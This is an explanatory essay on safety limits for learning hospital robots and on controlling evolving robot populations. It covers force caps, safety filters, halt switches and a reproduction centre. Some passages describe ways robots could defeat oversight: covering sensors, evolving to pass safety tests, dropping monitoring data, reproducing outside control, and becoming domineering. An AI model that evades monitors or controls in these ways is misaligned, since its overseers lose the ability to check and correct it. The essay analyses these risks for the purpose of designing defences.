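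Other unwanted goals get through because nobody thought to exclude them. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every common-sense limit on a robot that can do many jobs. Their examples include not handing whole blueberries to a one-year-old and not leaving a blanket on a heater. Someone who asks a robot to clean a kitchen assumes, without saying so, that it won't mix bleach and ammonia. Each of these rules is obvious once stated, but a list of prohibitions protects only against the dangers on it.

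The hospital can avoid depending on such a list by keeping each newly discovered goal inactive until a person approves it. The robot then couldn't pursue a goal that nobody had considered. If it found ten new goals a night and each took three minutes to review, somebody would spend half an hour reviewing them every morning. The reviewer should see a recording of how the robot came across each goal as well as the stored image, because an image of an open bag looks the same whether the robot or a patient unzipped it.

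Approval slows learning, since the robot can't build on a discovery until the next day. The hospital could skip approval in the locked training room, where there is little to damage, but it seems worth the delay in the corridor. The fixed task library that Fang and colleagues used is a stricter version of the same policy.

Limiting a robot's goals does not prevent it from pursuing a harmless goal in a harmful way. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a household robot moving a desk lamp whose cord is looped around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot's arm never touches the pitcher, but the cord drags it to the floor. A constitution would not prevent this by restricting goals, because any sensible one would allow a robot to move a lamp. In the hospital, a robot moving a bedside table could similarly pull on a drip line caught around the table's leg.

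Harm can also come from how the robot carries out a movement. Sinha and colleagues describe a robot that plans to pick up a bag of crisps, as its user wants, but crushes them with its grip. Harm can depend on earlier events too. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that wipes up paint, is interrupted while rinsing the cloth, and later uses the same cloth on a pale chair. Wiping a chair is a good goal, and the folded cloth looks clean. A hospital robot could carry an infection between rooms in the same way. Screening its goals one at a time wouldn't catch this, because the danger comes from the order in which it pursues them.

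Withdrawing a goal can be dangerous too. If the engineer deletes tray-carrying from the store while the robot is holding a tray of glasses, the robot no longer has a reason to keep the tray level. Tsai and colleagues argue that a robot's safety obligations should outlast the task that created them, so a robot that abandons a delivery should still put down what it is carrying. The deletion should therefore take effect only after the robot has set the tray down somewhere safe.

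## Limiting what a robot can do, whatever its goal

A robot can pursue an approved goal in a dangerous way, and it may find goals that nobody thought to exclude. A hospital therefore also needs limits that work even when nobody knows why the robot is moving. These range in complexity from a weak motor, which needs no software, to a program that checks every command before it reaches the wheels and arm. Simpler limits are easier to trust but restrict the robot's work more.

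### Weak motors, zones and speed limits

Suppose the hospital robot's drive motors can exert at most 80 newtons, about the weight of 8 kg. If the robot traps a patient against a wall, it can't keep pressing harder than that, whether its goal was to deliver linen or to clear the corridor. An engineer can limit the arm's force in the same way, with a circuit that restricts the current to its motors. Sinha and colleagues point out that soft materials also help, because they reduce the harm when the control software fails.

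A force cap may leave the robot unable to move a loaded trolley, and it lengthens the robot's stopping distance because the motors also do the braking. At 80 newtons, this robot needs half a metre to stop from 1 metre per second, and at 40 newtons it would need a full metre. The cap also doesn't limit how hard a moving robot hits something. A robot that can't shift a trolley by pushing might learn to ram it. Its energy on impact grows with the square of its speed, from 10 joules at half a metre per second to 40 joules at 1 metre per second, so the hospital should cap its speed as well. Neither cap protects a drip line, which takes very little force to pull out.

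Zones limit where the robot can go. A locked door works even if the robot has lost track of its position. A mapped zone is only a line in software, so it depends on the robot's estimate of where it is. If that estimate can be wrong by 0.3 metres and the robot needs 0.5 metres to stop, the line must be at least 0.8 metres short of whatever it protects. The hospital also has to allow for the reach of the arm and for anything the robot might push across the line. (European machinery law refers to a machine's "movement space" too.)

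Speed limits near people shorten the distance the robot needs to stop. That distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the braking rate. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 1 metre per second squared, the hospital robot needs 0.8 metres to stop from 1 metre per second, but less than 0.3 metres from half that speed. The limit works only if a sensor detects the person, including someone who has fallen behind a trolley.

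### Stopping without doing harm

A stop function halts the robot when a person presses a button or a sensor detects danger. It needs a safe state, a condition in which the robot can remain without hurting anyone. Cutting the power doesn't always produce one, because an arm without brakes will drop and a robot that halts in front of a fire exit blocks it. Tsai and colleagues add that freezing can make some robots lose their balance.

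The load matters as well. Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, had a robot arm carry an open container of water and stop suddenly. They compared a fast stop that ignored the water with one that predicted how far the surface would tilt and tried to keep the tilt within 5 degrees. With the container moving at about half a metre per second and filled to a depth of 6 centimetres, the results were:

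| | Time to stop | Greatest tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Fast stop, first stopping point | 0.72 s | 26.4° |
| Load-aware stop, first stopping point | 0.99 s | 5.0° |
| Fast stop, second stopping point | 0.70 s | 8.9° |
| Load-aware stop, second stopping point | 0.68 s | 5.7° |

Protecting the load slowed the stop at one point in the arm's path but not at the other. The method assumes the arm may move in any direction while it stops, which would be risky beside a bed. It also needs a good model of the liquid. When the researchers deliberately set one of the model's main parameters 50% too high, in a test with deeper water, the tilt reached 7.7 degrees.

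The hospital robot has to brake more gently when it carries hot tea than when its tray is empty, so it has to start braking sooner. If its sensors trigger a stop just in time for an empty tray, they will trigger it too late for the tea, and the robot would either spill the tea or hit the person.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

A learned policy is usually too complex for an engineer to check fully. One solution is to let the policy drive but keep a simple controller ready to take over, which engineers call a Simplex architecture. The simple controller might only brake in a straight line and hold still. A monitor repeatedly calculates whether the simple controller could still prevent harm if it took over at the next check, and switches to it if not.

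Suppose the robot must stay half a metre from people and is approaching someone at 1 metre per second. It needs 0.5 metres to brake, and it travels 0.1 metres between checks if the monitor runs ten times a second. With the half-metre gap included, the monitor must switch when the person is 1.1 metres away. If the person might be walking towards the robot at the same speed, they could cover another 1.1 metres before it stops, so the monitor must switch at 2.2 metres.

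Engineers then have to verify only the monitor and the simple controller, however strange the learned policy is, but they have to do so for every load the robot might carry. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that makes the same delivery twice, once with an empty container and once with a container full of water. Its usual stop works the first time but throws water towards a person the second time. Engineers also have to decide when the monitor should return control to the learned policy. If it does so as soon as the robot has stopped, the policy may drive straight at the person again.

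### How a safety filter works

A takeover controller replaces the learned policy completely, even when a small correction would have been enough. A safety filter checks each command and changes it only as much as needed to keep the robot within a stated limit.

One common design uses a control barrier function, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Control Barrier Functions*. The function, *h*, is positive when the robot is safely within its limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. To keep the robot at least half a metre from a person, let *h* be the distance between them in metres minus 0.5. The filter then requires

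d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*h*

with time in seconds. In other words, the robot may use up its safety margin only at a rate proportional to the margin it has left.

If the person is standing still, the margin shrinks at the speed of the robot's approach, so that speed can't exceed *h*:

- At 1.5 metres, *h* is 1, and the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second.
- At 0.7 metres, *h* is 0.2, and it may approach at up to 0.2 metres per second.
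- At 0.5 metres, *h* is 0, and it may not approach at all.

A robot that starts at 1.5 metres and always approaches at the highest permitted speed will be 0.87 metres away after one second, 0.64 metres after two and 0.55 metres after three. It keeps getting closer to 0.5 metres but never reaches it.

The same rule can force the robot to back away. Suppose the person is 0.7 metres away and walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second. If the robot retreats at *r* metres per second, the margin changes at *r* − 1 metres per second. The rule requires *r* − 1 ≥ −0.2, so the robot must retreat at 0.8 metres per second or more.

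Ames and colleagues contrast this rule with earlier ones. Some required that *h* never decrease, which would stop the hospital robot from moving any closer to a patient, even one at the far end of a corridor. A result from the 1940s restricts movement only at the limit, where d*h*/d*t* must not be negative. A robot that obeyed only that condition could travel at full speed until it was half a metre from the patient, and would then have to stop instantly. The newer rule slows the robot gradually as it approaches.

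The filter chooses the permitted command closest to the one the policy proposed. Suppose the robot is 0.7 metres from a patient and its policy proposes moving forward at 0.3 metres per second and sideways at 0.4. The filter cuts the forward speed to 0.2 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. It does the same whether the robot is making a delivery, practising or pursuing a goal that nobody foresaw.

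Engineers can attach a filter to a policy they don't understand, because the filter needs only the proposed command. *VLSA* (2025) describes a filter for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions directly into movements. It represents the robot's gripper and nearby obstacles as ellipsoids and corrects any movement that would make them collide. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) notes that other teams have added similar filters to these models, and that the filters run quickly and interfere little.

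Engineers can also make a filter more cautious. If the hospital changed the rule to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −0.5*h*, a robot 1.5 metres away could approach at no more than half a metre per second. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a similar setting, a single number that determines how early the filter intervenes.

### What the guarantee assumes

Ames and colleagues prove that a robot that starts within its limit and always obeys the rule will stay within it. The proof assumes that the sensors and the model of the robot's movement are correct, and that the robot can always brake or retreat as the rule requires.

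If the distance sensor reads 0.2 metres too far, a robot that obeys a rule to stay half a metre from patients may come within 0.3 metres of one. An engineer who wants a true gap of half a metre should therefore set the filter to 0.7 metres. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that when disturbances affect a system, the guarantee holds only for a relaxed version of the limit. If an error pushes the robot past the limit, the rule makes it move back, but by then it may have hit someone. The rule does not protect a person the sensors miss.

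The worked example also assumes that the robot's speed changes as soon as the filter commands it. To approach a patient at the highest permitted speed from 1.5 metres away, the 80 kg robot must brake at 1 metre per second squared, which is the most it can manage. Suppose it has taught itself to tow a 120 kg trolley. Its 80 newtons of braking force must now slow 200 kg, so it can brake at only 0.4 metres per second squared. If it is moving at the permitted 1 metre per second when it is 1.5 metres from the patient, it needs 1.25 metres to stop and ends up only 0.25 metres away.

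Ames and colleagues describe how to fix this by basing *h* on a backup manoeuvre such as braking. The filter predicts how close the robot would come to the patient if it started braking now, and keeps that predicted distance above half a metre. The towing robot could then travel at no more than 0.89 metres per second when it is 1.5 metres from the patient. This works only if the filter's prediction accounts for the trolley.

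Sometimes no command satisfies the rule. A robot that can reverse at only half a metre per second can't retreat at 0.8. Even a faster robot may run out of space. If someone walks towards it at 1 metre per second from 1.5 metres away, and it has 2 metres of clear floor behind it, it will back into the wall after about three seconds. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives mathematical tests for whether such conflicts can arise, but only for systems with fairly simple dynamics. The hospital must decide what the robot does when the filter has no solution. Standing still is usually the best choice, because a person can stop before walking into a stationary robot.

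### What a distance rule misses

Suppose a patient goes to the bathroom and leaves a bag on a chair. The hospital robot unzips the bag and takes out a phone. The nearest person is 4 metres away, so *h* is 3.5 and the filter passes every command unchanged. The robot has invaded the patient's privacy and may lose the phone, but it hasn't broken the distance rule.

An engineer could add a second function that keeps the gripper away from bags but, like a written rule against opening them, it would also stop the robot from fetching things for a bag's owner. The robot's positions and speeds would be the same whether or not it had the owner's permission. Sinha and colleagues describe traditional robot safety as avoiding a set of unsafe physical states, and they consider it extremely hard to define states that capture both the physical facts of a scene and its meaning.

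### Filters that take meaning into account

Recent filters use models trained on images and text to deal with part of this problem. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, describe how CORE, the system that draws boundaries from camera images, does this:

1. A vision-language model identifies what matters for safety in the image and writes rules, such as staying on the floor, keeping away from the area around a wet-floor sign, or not passing between traffic cones.
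2. A second model finds those objects in the image, and the software marks the safe and unsafe areas on a map.
3. A barrier function keeps the robot out of the unsafe areas.

The team tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In 30 of the 60 trials, reaching the destination would have taken the robot into an area that was physically clear but off limits, such as one behind a line of cones. CORE kept the robot out in 28 of these. A version whose rules came from a language model before the robot had observed the area succeeded in 5, and a filter that only avoided obstacles succeeded in none. On a real four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 13 of 15 such trials and the obstacle filter again in none. The filter's failure is unsurprising because the team chose hazards that obstacle avoidance couldn't handle. The poor performance of rules written before the robot had observed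 the area is the stronger finding.

CORE's guarantee is also weaker than a distance filter's. Ravichandran and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of journeys will stay out of unsafe areas if the vision-language model detects hazards as reliably as it did when they measured it. A hospital robot that made 20 journeys a night could meet that standard and still enter an unsafe area on two of them. The model took 4.1 seconds per image on average, during which a robot moving at half a metre per second travels about 2 metres. In two simulated trials, the model produced the right rule too late.

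*Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) describes a filter that updates every 0.017 seconds without waiting for the vision-language model. The model takes 0.158 seconds on average to respond and only adjusts how cautious the filter is. The system gave a person 0.405 metres more clearance than a harmless object in the same position. If the model misclassified a patient as a chair, the patient would lose the extra clearance, but the filter would still treat them as an obstacle.

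Other filters let people set the limits. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes one that accepts instructions such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle", and tests it on simulated arms that grab objects, wipe surfaces and stack blocks. Limits can also depend on what the robot is carrying. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a filter restricted an arm differently depending on whether it held a cup of water or a dry sponge.

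A filter can also act before a hazard occurs. Kim, Fradi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Semantic Safety*, simulated a four-legged robot walking towards a loose ceiling fixture, a stack of blocks about to be hit by a ball, or a row of falling dominoes. A vision-language model predicted what would move and when, and the filter made sure the robot could still brake without ending up in the path of a falling object. In one trial, the robot began braking 2.9 seconds before the fixture came loose. Over 150 trials, it avoided collisions 99.3% of the time. The rate was 43.3% for a filter with the same braking manoeuvre that used only the objects' current positions, and 20.0% for a plain barrier filter.

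That is a large improvement, though only in simulation. The method protects only against objects on a list someone has supplied, and it assumes the robot's own actions don't affect how those objects move. It therefore wouldn't stop a robot from moving a lamp whose cord is caught around a glass pitcher. None of these filters would reliably detect whether a patient had given permission to open a bag.

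### How often filters block useful work

Ravichandran and colleagues also tested CORE on journeys that were already safe. It blocked 1 of 30 in simulation and 2 of 15 on the real robot, whereas the obstacle filter blocked none. Some journeys were blocked because errors in measuring depth created obstacles that weren't there. In one real trial, the vision-language model wrote a rule that was too strict. If the hospital robot made 40 deliveries a day and CORE blocked them at the rate of the real trials, about five a day would fail. Fifteen trials are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but it is worth measuring before buying such a filter.

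Kim and colleagues' results provide less evidence about whether the robot can do useful work, because they counted a trial as safe if the robot stopped without a collision, even if it never reached its destination. Most of those trials would also count as safe if the robot never moved.

Distance filters can also stop a robot from doing its work. Suppose a nurse is standing between the hospital robot and the laboratory. The policy's command is to drive straight ahead, and the filter reduces the forward speed almost to zero. Because the command includes no sideways movement, the robot stays in front of the nurse even if there is room to go around. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, and cases where a filter puts a system into an endless loop. A route planner that accounts for the filter can solve the problem when there is enough space.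 But if the nurse is in the middle of a corridor 2 metres wide, there may be only 0.75 metres on each side, and a robot 0.6 metres wide cannot pass because it needs 1.1 metres to keep the required distance.

A filter that often blocks a robot's work can create its own safety problem. Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot that asks for help too often can overwhelm its supervisors. Staff who have to rescue a stuck robot every hour may also ask someone to switch the filter off.

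### Comparing the limits

| Limit | What it guarantees | What it costs | How learning can weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force cap | No sustained push above the cap | Heavy jobs, and sometimes braking | The robot learns to use run-ups or levers |
| Locked door | The robot stays out while the door is locked | All work behind the door | The robot learns to open it |
| Mapped zone | The robot stays out if its position estimate is right | Usable space near the line | The robot learns to push things across the line |
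| Speed limit near people | A short stopping distance once a sensor detects someone | Slower journeys | The robot learns to move heavier loads |
| Stop function | A safe state on command, for the loads engineers tested | Interrupted work | New loads and postures make the stop unsafe |
| Takeover controller | A safe response in time, if the model is right | Frequent stops near people | New skills create situations that the backup can't handle |
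| Distance filter | A minimum distance, if all three assumptions hold | Detours and blocked journeys | New loads change how the robot brakes |
| Context filter | At best, a probability of avoiding the hazards it recognises | Delay, computing power and false alarms | New skills create hazards it doesn't recognise |

Limits that cover more kinds of harm offer weaker guarantees. A force cap works even in the dark with a broken camera, but it does not protect privacy. CORE can respond to a warning sign but sometimes misreads one. The hospital should therefore add a context filter to the simpler limits rather than replace them. In the corridor, for example, the robot could have capped motors, a low top speed, a distance filter and a stop button, plus a context filter to close off areas around spills and cones.

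### Why to keep limits outside the learned part

A separate distance filter stays the same however much the policy learns. It is small enough for an engineer to check, and its proof covers any command the policy might produce. An engineer could instead train the policy to keep its distance by subtracting points from its reward whenever the robot comes too close to someone. But a penalty discourages the robot from coming close without preventing it, and the policy changes with practice every night, so a test from last week may no longer apply.

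This reasoning depends on the robot having no way around the limit. Tsai and colleagues assume that the software carrying out tasks may fail but can't bypass the safety mechanism. To meet that condition, the hospital robot's filter should run on its own processor, the learning software should have no permission to alter the filter, and every command to the motors should pass through it. The robot's arm could also press the button that resets an emergency stop or leave a sheet hanging over the distance sensor. If the filter treated a covered sensor as an empty corridor, the robot would speed up, and it might learn to repeat whatever action had covered the sensor. The filter should instead stop the robot whenever a sensor is blocked.

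A separate filter can still share its mistakes with the rest of the robot. Tsai and colleagues point out that a planner, a monitor and a controller may each work as designed while relying on the same outdated picture of the room. An attacker could exploit this shared reliance, for example by editing warning signs out of the robot's camera images, as Sinha and colleagues describe. A distance sensor that only the filter uses would help, though no sensor detects everything. A hot glass looks much like a cold one, so a robot with only cameras may hand a patient the hot one. There is also less research on deliberate attacks than on collisions. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with less attention to cybersecurity.

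Keeping context filters separate helps less, because they contain large learned models of their own. One precaution is to let such a model add restrictions but never remove them. The half-metre rule then still applies if the model mistakes a patient for a chair. If it mistakes a shadow for a spill, the robot only takes a longer route.

A policy can also come to depend on its filter. If the hospital robot practises with the filter on, driving straight at people may never lead to a collision, so the policy may not learn to slow down by itself. If a technician then switches the filter off for maintenance, or copies the policy to a robot without one, that robot may drive at people at full speed.

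## Limiting how evolving robots reproduce and what they inherit

A force cap or a safety filter limits only the robot that has it. If robots could produce other robots that differed from their parents, a new robot might have stronger motors, a longer arm or no filter. The people responsible would then have to limit the number of new robots and what each one inherits.

Robots can evolve physically only if something builds new bodies, the offspring inherit their parents' features with some variation, and the robots that perform better in the real world leave more offspring. Engineers have managed each of these, but rarely all three together.

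### From printed designs to a robot fabricator

In 2000, Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack used simulation to evolve simple robots made of bars and motors, then printed the bodies of the best ones. *Toward Growing Robots*, a review, notes that people still had to assemble the parts, add the motors and load the programs. Selection ended before any of the robots were built. In 2005, Zykov, Lipson and others demonstrated modular robots that built physical copies of themselves, but the copies were identical, so there were no differences to select among.

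*Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development* (Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida, 2015) describes an experiment that moved evolution into hardware. A robot arm, the "mother", glued modules together, placed each new robot in a test area and used the results to design the next ones. It built 500 robots, and a typical run had ten generations of ten. IEEE Spectrum's *Mother Robots Build Children Robots to Experiment With Artificial Evolution* reports that fitness rose by more than 40% over ten generations in every experiment. The robots had no sensors and only one type of motor. Some with identical genotypes behaved quite differently, so even an exact copy of an approved robot may not behave like the original.

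The Robot Baby Project of 2016 put parents and offspring in the same place. *Real World Evolution of Robot Morphologies* (2017) describes how the project added a child to its robot population. People assembled the robots by hand from printed and ready-made parts.

The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, a collaboration between British and Dutch universities, set out to automate that step. In 2019, *The ARE Robot Fabricator*, by Hale, Buchanan and colleagues, described a machine that prints a plastic skeleton to fit each genotype. A robot arm then attaches ready-made "organs", such as a sensor, a wheel or the "brain" with its battery, and connects the cables, though at that stage people still carried the skeleton from the printer and fitted the wheels.

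### The 2021 forecast at its halfway point

*Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) forecast that the first robots to reproduce and evolve at least semi-autonomously would probably arrive within a decade, that is, by 2031.

The most complete attempt since then used the same project's fabricator. Buchanan, Le Goff and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Software-Hardware Integration in Evolutionary Robotics*, combined simulated and physical evolution in a cycle:

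1. Ten simulated populations produce 50 robot designs each.
2. Software picks five of the 500 designs, favouring high scores and unusual bodies, for the fabricator to build.
3. Each physical robot runs ten times with the controller it had in simulation, tries 80 variations of that controller, and runs ten more times with the best one.
4. The best physical robots supply the starting designs for the next simulated populations.

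The robots had to visit as many of an arena's 64 floor tiles as they could. The team built 20 robots over four rounds. The robots' performance before any further learning improved in the second round and fell in the third, although the overall trend was upward. Printing one skeleton took about four hours. Only 11 of the 20 assemblies succeeded, partly because the arm had no camera and couldn't detect when a component was out of place. One failure could cause several more, so a person had to watch.

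Other teams have made progress on self-assembly without evolution. Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025), in *Robot metabolism*, built bar-shaped modules that join with magnets. A robot made of them could absorb loose modules, drop a dead one and pick up a replacement, and help other modules fold into a pyramid. An operator controlled the modules in every physical experiment. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Budding*, demonstrated reproduction. A person steered a parent robot around a floor until it had collected enough spare modules, which folded into a second robot and broke away. This worked once with a three-module body and once with a five-module body. The offspring were identical to their parents, and nobody has yet tested whether they can reproduce.

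The "legged metamachines" of 2026 are closer to Lipson and Pollack's work. According to IFLScience's *These robots evolved in an AI simulation*, they evolved inside a computer before researchers built them. They are much hardier than the robots of 2000. Northwestern University's *Evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die* (2026) reports that a metamachine keeps moving after losing a leg, and that the leg can roll back to rejoin it. But the metamachines evolved only in simulation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cautions that earlier research of this kind, which evolved bodies and controllers together in simulation, doesn't show that a robot in service can redesign its own hardware.

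Whether the forecast has already come true depends on what "semi-autonomously" means. If it's enough for a machine to build varied offspring while a person supervises, the mother robot had done that six years before the forecast. If the robots have to reproduce and evolve with little help, nobody has come close, and the obstacle is manufacturing. In *From R.U.R. to Robot Evolution*, Nitschke and Eiben point out that printers can't yet make a complete working robot unless it is very simple, and they expect printed motors, processors and sensors in the coming decade. The forecast could still come true by 2031, but nine of 20 assemblies failed, which suggests that it was optimistic.

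### What evolution adds to the risk

Eiben, Ellers and their co-authors argue that second-order engineering weakens people's influence over the finished robot. An engineer who designs a robot directly can change the part that causes trouble, but one who designs an evolutionary system can change only the rules for variation, selection and construction, and chance determines much of what follows. Ethical and safety requirements therefore have to become requirements on the evolutionary system.

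Eiben and colleagues give two reasons why the results of robot evolution are hard to foresee. Evolution produces many arbitrary bodies for each good one, and some of them may be dangerous. Inherited features can also take on new uses. A hospital robot's offspring might inherit a hook that evolved for pulling trolleys and use it to pull cables out of walls. An assessor therefore has to consider how the population could evolve as well as what the present robots can do.

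They connect a different risk with each part of the process:

- Multiplication risk comes from reproduction. The population grows until it uses up space, energy or materials. As with locusts, each individual may be harmless while the swarm does serious damage.
- Maladaptation risk comes from selection. A feature helps robots with their task and harms people, as when robots dismantle houses for the stones or cut up car tyres for the rubber. In the worst case, robots injure people who get in their way.
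- Domination risk comes from abilities that emerge without anyone selecting for them. Robots that had become cleverer, stronger or more even-tempered than people might start arranging people's lives, much as a parent restricts a child. Nobody need suffer physical harm, but people would lose some of their autonomy.

None of the examples of the first two risks requires human-level intelligence. Eiben and colleagues compare evolved robots to ants and wasps, which together achieve what no single insect could. The danger is therefore easier to take seriously than one that depends on a superintelligent machine, though it is not necessarily imminent.

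Maladaptation has the strongest evidence, because evolved designs have exploited badly written fitness functions for decades, as Sims's toppling creatures did. Multiplication would follow once robots could obtain parts, but at present they depend on people for motors and batteries. Domination is the most speculative of the three and has the least to do with evolution, since a hospital could come to organise its wards around a scheduling program that nobody had evolved.

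### How quickly a population could grow

Suppose the maker of the hospital robot starts with ten robots, every robot, including the offspring, makes two offspring every 30 days, and nobody retires any. The population triples every 30 days, so after 180 days there are 10 × 3⁶ = 7,290 robots. If a reproduction centre makes all the new robots instead, and can make at most two a day, there are at most 10 + (2 × 180) = 370 robots after 180 days.

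| Day | Robots reproducing freely | Centre making two a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 30 | 70 |
| 60 | 90 | 130 |
| 90 | 270 | 190 |
| 120 | 810 | 250 |
| 150 | 2,430 | 310 |
| 180 | 7,290 | 370 |

For the first two months, a centre running at full capacity produces more robots than free reproduction would, so someone looking at the figures on day 60 might conclude that the centre is unnecessary. The difference in growth matters most when people are slow to notice a problem. If a fault appears on day 150 and nobody acts for 30 days, free reproduction adds 4,860 robots, while the centre adds 60.

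Retiring robots helps much less without a cap. If every parent were retired as soon as it had produced its two offspring, the population would still double every 30 days and reach 640 by day 180. With the centre, retiring each robot after 60 days would hold the population at about 120.

The cap of two a day is realistic. Buchanan and colleagues estimate that one fabricator with one printer can make two robots a day, or about ten a week if it runs only during working hours. With three printers it could make six a day, and two such fabricators could make 12, for a total of up to 2,170 robots by day 180. If slow printing is all that limits production, buying more printers will remove the cap, so the maker should write the number into the centre's rules and have someone other than the production manager approve any increase.

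The supply of parts also limits how much the robot population can grow. Reaching 7,290 robots with the five-module body from *Robotic Budding* would take 36,450 modules, and people would have to manufacture all of them.

### One reproduction centre and a halt switch

Eiben, Ellers and their co-authors propose a reproduction centre as the main control. Because no robot can reproduce anywhere else, people can count the robots, cap the daily number, test each one before release and stop evolution with a single switch. Hale and colleagues had already adopted the idea for their fabricator. They cite ethics and safety as their reasons for rejecting robots that copy themselves, divide like cells, lay eggs or become pregnant. Nitschke and Eiben observe that such a centre is a single point of failure for the robots, which is why it's useful to people.

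The switch stops births but doesn't affect the robots already at work, so on day 180 the maker would still have to find and recall up to 370 of them. If a dangerous feature had appeared on day 90, many of the robots carrying it would be on the wards. Each robot therefore also needs its own stop function, and the centre needs a list of where every robot is.

The population could also find another way to reproduce. Eiben and colleagues call this the "Jurassic Park scenario", after the story in which captive dinosaurs breed against their keepers' plans, and consider it very unlikely. Robots can't do this if their parts come from a printer and a storeroom that they can't enter. Robots made of self-joining modules could do it more easily, because they need only a loose module on the floor. A builder who chooses such modules because they are easy to repair gives up some of the protection that a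 centre provides.

One remedy is to control an ingredient that every robot needs to work. The maker could, for example, issue a coded processor for each approved robot and supply no spares. But robots might take the ingredient from other robots. The robots that Wyder and colleagues built can already incorporate modules from their surroundings, although only under an operator's control. If 370 processors exist and robots can reuse them, no more than 370 robots can work at once, but the number of generations is unlimited, so controlling the processors would limit multiplication but not maladaptation.

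A halt switch is hardest to reach in the places where evolving robots would be most useful. *AutoFac* (Nitschke and Howard, 2021) proposes a robot factory for the deep sea or other planets that would design, build, test and recycle robots for years without human intervention. The factory could adapt to unforeseen conditions, but a signal to stop it might arrive late or not at all. A safer design would stop the factory unless it regularly received permission to continue, but then a broken antenna would end the mission.

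### Limits on what offspring inherit

A dangerous robot is easiest to reject before it is built. Its genotype is a file, so software can inspect it before the fabricator starts. Eiben and colleagues suggest destroying any genotype that fails a safety test. Hale and colleagues already run a similar check to find out whether the fabricator can build a design.

Suppose the maker stocks only weak drive motors of 40 newtons each. The original hospital robot has two, so it can push with at most 80 newtons. But evolution can change the number of motors, so weak motors alone don't limit a robot's total force. A descendant with six could push with 240 newtons. A check that adds up the motors' force would catch this in a fraction of a second, and similar checks could limit weight and reach. These checks wouldn't show how the robot will behave, because that also depends on its controller and on what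 it learns.

Offspring can inherit learned behaviour too. *Machine Zygote* (2026), a study of inheritance in artificial agents, cites experiments from 2019 in which newborn robots inherited the structure of a parent's controller, and others from 2023 that made the learned settings heritable as well. Buchanan and colleagues' simulations keep an archive of the best controllers to give new robots a head start, which saves a lot of time. But if one hospital robot learned to open patients' bags, its descendants might be able to do so from their first day. The maker could let offspring inherit bodies but start learning afresh, which would be slow, or let them inherit only skills a person had reviewed.

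Eiben and colleagues also consider "value loading", Nick Bostrom's term for building values into a machine. For instance, robots might have no wish to reproduce outside the centre. Such a value can disappear as the population evolves. If a mutation disabled it in 1% of births, a line of descent would have about a 10% chance of losing it within ten generations (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Selection, which this calculation leaves out, would make the problem worse, because any robot that lost the value and found a way to reproduce outside the centre would leave extra offspring, most of them also without it.

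They therefore want to combine fixed values with features that can change, and to screen every newborn robot for those values before it leaves the centre. They acknowledge that this requires new technology. The simplest version would protect the limits from mutation by putting them on a separate processor that the centre installs in every robot. Even then, the limits may not suit a robot whose body has evolved. A filter designed for a robot that can brake in half a metre will fail on a descendant that is twice as heavy.

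The project's plan for a robot's life, the Triangle of Life, has three stages: construction, infancy and maturity. During infancy, robots learn basic skills in a training area, and those that fail don't reproduce. Researchers could also screen robots for safety there by testing whether they stop for people. But a safety test is also a form of selection, so robots could evolve to pass it without being safe, as Ofria's digital organisms evolved to pass his test.

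### Forecasting and recording the population

With a good enough simulation, people could see what the next generations would be like and intervene early. Eiben and colleagues admit that predicting real robot evolution is out of reach, but argue that a forecast can be useful without being exact, as weather forecasts are.

Buchanan and colleagues' results show that even a short forecast would be hard. They compared six robots that had performed about equally well in simulation, each visiting 14 to 18 tiles. On the real floor, the wheeled robots often caught on the edges of tiles, while the legged ones generally did better. After the robots tried other controllers, the wheeled ones improved the most. The simulation's error varied with the robot's body, so a forecast that worked for one generation could fail for the next. Weather forecasters have an advantage because the laws of physics stay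 the same from day to day.

Their method also ranks physical robots partly by "evolvability", which measures how much a robot's design varies when its genotype mutates. Software mutates each genotype 100 times and compares the resulting bodies with the original. Favouring robots with high scores helps evolution explore different designs, but it also selects parents whose offspring are hardest to predict. A maker who cared more about safety might favour robots with low scores.

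Forecasts depend on data, and Eiben and colleagues think robots are more likely to evade monitoring than to escape from the centre. Robots might stop sharing data about what they do, even if none of them intended to evade monitoring. If transmitting used up battery power, robots that transmitted less could work longer, score higher and leave more offspring. The proposed answer is a compulsory recorder like an aircraft's black box. It should have its own battery, and the centre should refuse to breed from any robot whose recording has gaps. Somebody also has to read the recordings. Spending ten minutes a day on each of 370 robots would take nearly 62 hours of work a day, so software would have to do most of it, and it might miss behaviour its designers hadn't thought to look for.

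### When people become attached

The controls described so far depend on people being willing to use them. Eiben and colleagues warn that people grow fond of robots, because human emotions evolved for dealing with other people and familiar animals. Robots might evolve big eyes, appealing movements or endearing sounds, and people could then give the robots they liked extra energy, allow them to reproduce, or spare them from being switched off.

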